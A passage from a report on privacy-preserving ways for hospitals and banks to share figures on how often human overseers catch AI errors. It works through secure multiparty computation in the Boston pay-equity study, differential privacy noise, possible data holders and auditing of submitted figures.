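Hospitals can answer a coordinator's queries without releasing patients' records, but the coordinator still learns, for example, that one hospital caught only five of 20 errors. A series of narrow queries can also expose an individual. If the coordinator asks for the number of missed alerts in March and then for the same number excluding patients over 90, the difference may come from a single patient. Hospitals therefore need a minimum count for each answer and the power to refuse queries. The coordinator also can't investigate odd results directly. If one hospital reports a detection rate of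 100%, only someone with access to its records can find out whether its clinicians are excellent or its reviewers are lenient.

### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation can also hide each institution's totals. This family of techniques lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. Boston has used it since 2015 to study pay.

*PETs in Practice*, a case study from the Open Data Institute (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), describes a city that wanted to compare what local employers paid men and women. Employers supported the idea but worried about the legal and commercial risks of sharing payroll data. Organisations that might have held the data also feared lawsuits. Boston University offered to run a calculation that would not require anyone to hold the raw figures.

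Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, describe the method. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which ran the study, first created a public key that anyone could use to encrypt a message and a private key that only the Council could use to read it. The calculation then had four steps:

1. Each employer added a secret random number, called a mask, to its real figure and sent the masked figure to the university's server.
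2. The employer encrypted the mask with the Council's public key and sent that to the server too.
3. The server added up the masked figures.
4. The Council decrypted the masks, added them up and subtracted their sum from the server's total.

Three banks could use the same steps to count the AI errors their officers had missed.

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
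| Random mask | 512 | 847 | 233 | 1,592 |
| Masked figure | 572 | 857 | 263 | 1,692 |

The server holds the masked figures but can't read the masks. The Council, which can read them, receives only the total of the masked figures (1,692) and subtracts the total of the masks (1,592) to get 100. Real masks come from an enormous range, so a masked figure gives no hint of the original. The Boston software does this for every cell of a spreadsheet at once, so banks could total their caught and missed errors and calculate an average detection rate. If each bank also submitted its own rate and the square of that rate, the totals would show how much the rates varied between banks.

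The protection fails if the university and the Council collude, because they could combine the masked figures with the masks to recover every employer's data. Lapets and colleagues relied on the reputational and legal damage that collusion would cause both organisations to deter it. Some employers still wanted non-disclosure agreements, although the data they submitted was meaningless without the masks. The researchers suggest that an enforceable "non-collusion agreement" would be more useful.

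The final result can also reveal information about a single contributor. The software required at least five contributors to calculate a total, but a minimum doesn't prevent people from comparing totals. If six banks miss 148 errors between them, and repeating the calculation without one bank gives 120, that bank missed 28. In *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) started from the Boston study and measured how much average salaries disclose about one participant, including when the calculation is repeated with overlapping participants.

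Secrecy makes mistakes harder to fix. The Boston software warned employers about suspicious entries and let them resubmit during a session, which usually lasted two weeks. After the session ended, one company's mistake could spoil the total, and nobody would be able to find the mistake. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues describe recovery from incorrect submissions as difficult and often impossible in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*. The Council also had to decide on its questions before each session. If analysts of an oversight benchmark realised too late that they should have separated easy errors from hard ones, they would have to wait for the next round.

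The Boston project took two years to launch, mostly because the team had to win employers' trust and make the software easy to use. About 40 employers took part in 2015 and 114 in 2017. The latest round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Each participant can see its own rank but not the other participants' names or ranks. Banks might accept a benchmark on those terms, but it wouldn't help a borrower choose between two banks.

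### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal by adding random noise to it. Suppose there are two versions of a log, one with a particular decision and one without it. The noise must make every possible result almost as likely with one version as with the other. Formally, for any set of results Y:

Pr(result from log 1 is in Y) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from log 2 is in Y)

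The same must hold with the two logs swapped. The privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, including the decision can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, and smaller values protect more. The usual method for counts draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on each side:

standard deviation of noise = √2 × (most that one protected unit can change the count)/ε

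One decision can change a count by at most one, so the standard deviation of the added noise at ε = 1 is about 1.4. About 95% of the time, the published count will be within three of the true one. A difference of three matters little if a hospital caught 400 errors, but it can make the count useless if the hospital caught four, since the published figure could be one or seven.

Protecting an overseer is much harder than protecting a single decision. If she made 500 of the decisions in the log, removing them could change the count by 500, so the noise added to the count has to be 500 times as large.

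| What the noise protects | Standard deviation | As a share of 4 | As a share of 400 | As a share of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1.4 | 35% | 0.4% | 0.003% |
| An overseer with 500 decisions | 707 | 17,700% | 177% | 1.4% |

A national total of 50,000 overrides would still be useful with this much noise, but one hospital's figures would not. Protecting patients would require an intermediate amount. If no patient's stay produced more than eight decisions, protecting a whole stay would require noise with a standard deviation of about 11.

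Institutions must therefore decide what to protect before they choose ε. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) calls this choice foundational and argues that system designers need more detailed guidance on it. The wrong choice can leave people exposed. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) tested whether an attacker could tell if someone's movements were included in published totals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored at least 0.9 when the noise protected only single visits at ε = 1, but below 0.55 when it protected a person's whole day. Location data include counts for many places and times, so a benchmark with a few totals would give an attacker much less information.

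Capping how many decisions each overseer contributes can reduce the noise. Suppose 199 loan officers each made 50 decisions, one made 500, and together they overrode the AI about 5% of the time. Protecting the busiest officer would add noise of 707 to a count of about 520 overrides. If the bank used only 50 of that officer's decisions, the noise would fall to 71 on a count of about 500. But *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) warns that caps can discard useful data and introduce bias. For example, if the busiest officer worked so fast because he accepted every AI recommendation, the cap would remove most of the evidence that he did so.

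Noise that protects single decisions is a minor problem compared with chance. If a bank's officers caught 40 errors and missed 60, adding noise to both counts would typically move the detection rate by about one percentage point, while the small sample gives that rate a margin of error of about ten points either way. Repeated publication is a greater concern, because an overseer may appear in all twelve monthly reports, while each decision appears in only one. If every report protects her at ε = 1, the guarantee for the year weakens to ε = 12, which permits a result to be more than 160,000 times as likely with her data as without it.

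Differential privacy does not protect the original log. A breach of the raw data would completely nullify the guarantee, as Near and Darais (2023) point out in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that the US standards agency NIST replaced with a final version in 2025. They also warn that some techniques can magnify bias. For example, the same amount of noise distorts a small ethnic group's figures more than a large one's. Noise that protects single decisions also does not hide the institution's performance, since anyone can still see that the bank's officers caught about 40% of errors.

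### Who could hold the data

A regulator can require every institution it supervises to take part and can inspect the original records. But overseers may be less candid about mistakes if the body collecting the data can also punish their employer, and secrecy rules may prevent a banking regulator from naming banks. A banking regulator also has no authority over hospitals, so a comparison across sectors would need at least two regulators to agree on definitions.

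A public body can require reporting and still protect confidentiality, as Massachusetts does by collecting workforce data from employers and publishing totals. Murphy, co-chair of the Boston Women's Workforce Council, said the purpose was economic progress, not punishment, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts Secretary Jones to Mark Workforce Equity Milestone*. The university's privacy technology supports the statewide analysis without revealing individual employers' payrolls, according to its article *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*.

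A professional registry has expertise that a general regulator may lack. The American College of Radiology, which runs the Assess-AI registry, can find radiologists to judge disputed scans, and its members may trust it more than a government inspector. But it can't compel hospitals to join, and the public may doubt a profession's assessment of itself. Loan officers have no obvious equivalent to this registry. A banking trade association could collect the data, but its members compete, so it would need strict controls on who could see which data.

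An independent intermediary, such as a university, could work with both hospitals and banks. It would need steady funding, and a court might order it to hand over any raw data it held, so it has good reason to hold only masked figures. Participation would be voluntary, and coverage could shrink, as it did in the Boston study, which covered about 16% of the area's workforce in 2017 and 11% in the latest round. Changes in membership can also affect the results. The study's measured pay gap fell from 21 cents per dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025, and some of that drop could reflect which employers took part. Analysts who receive only totals can't remove new members afterwards, so an oversight benchmark should plan a separate total for returning members.

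A registry is probably the best starting point for hospitals, because it takes clinical judgement to establish whether an AI output was wrong. A regulator looks better for banks, since it already has access to loan files. Either could have an independent intermediary calculate the shared averages and never see the other institutions' totals.

### Checking that the figures are true

None of these techniques can show that an institution submitted honest figures. If a bank's officers missed 60 errors and the bank enters 20, secure computation will correctly add the 20 to the total, and differential privacy will add noise. Lapets and colleagues state that analysts have to trust contributors to submit valid data. Software can reject impossible entries, such as more caught errors than known errors, but it would accept the 20 because that number is possible. Secrecy also makes misreporting safer,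 because nobody can notice that one bank's figures look too good.

Someone therefore has to inspect a sample of the original records. An auditor could visit the bank, choose 50 decisions at random and have an expert judge whether each AI output was right. If the bank had recorded false verdicts for 10% of its decisions, the chance that the sample would include none of them is about 0.5%. If it had falsified only 2%, the chance would be 36%, so one audit of this size can miss selective cheating. The auditor would see personal data, but only for 50 people, and would not take copies.

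The bank might alter its log before the auditor arrives. To guard against this, it could send the benchmark's operator a cryptographic fingerprint of the log each month, which is a short code calculated from the whole file. The code doesn't reveal the log's contents, and it changes if anyone edits a single entry. The auditor could later recalculate it to confirm that the file was the same. But the fingerprint can't show that the entries were true when the bank first made them.

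Tests on fictional cases avoid many of these difficulties. If an outside body writes the loan applications and chooses which recommendations are wrong, the test uses no real applicant's data, and the body can mark the officers' responses without relying on the bank's verdicts. It can also assign each fictional applicant an ethnic group without collecting anyone's sensitive data. The officers' scores would still be personal data, so the body should store them under codes and give the bank only an average, unless the officers have agreed otherwise.
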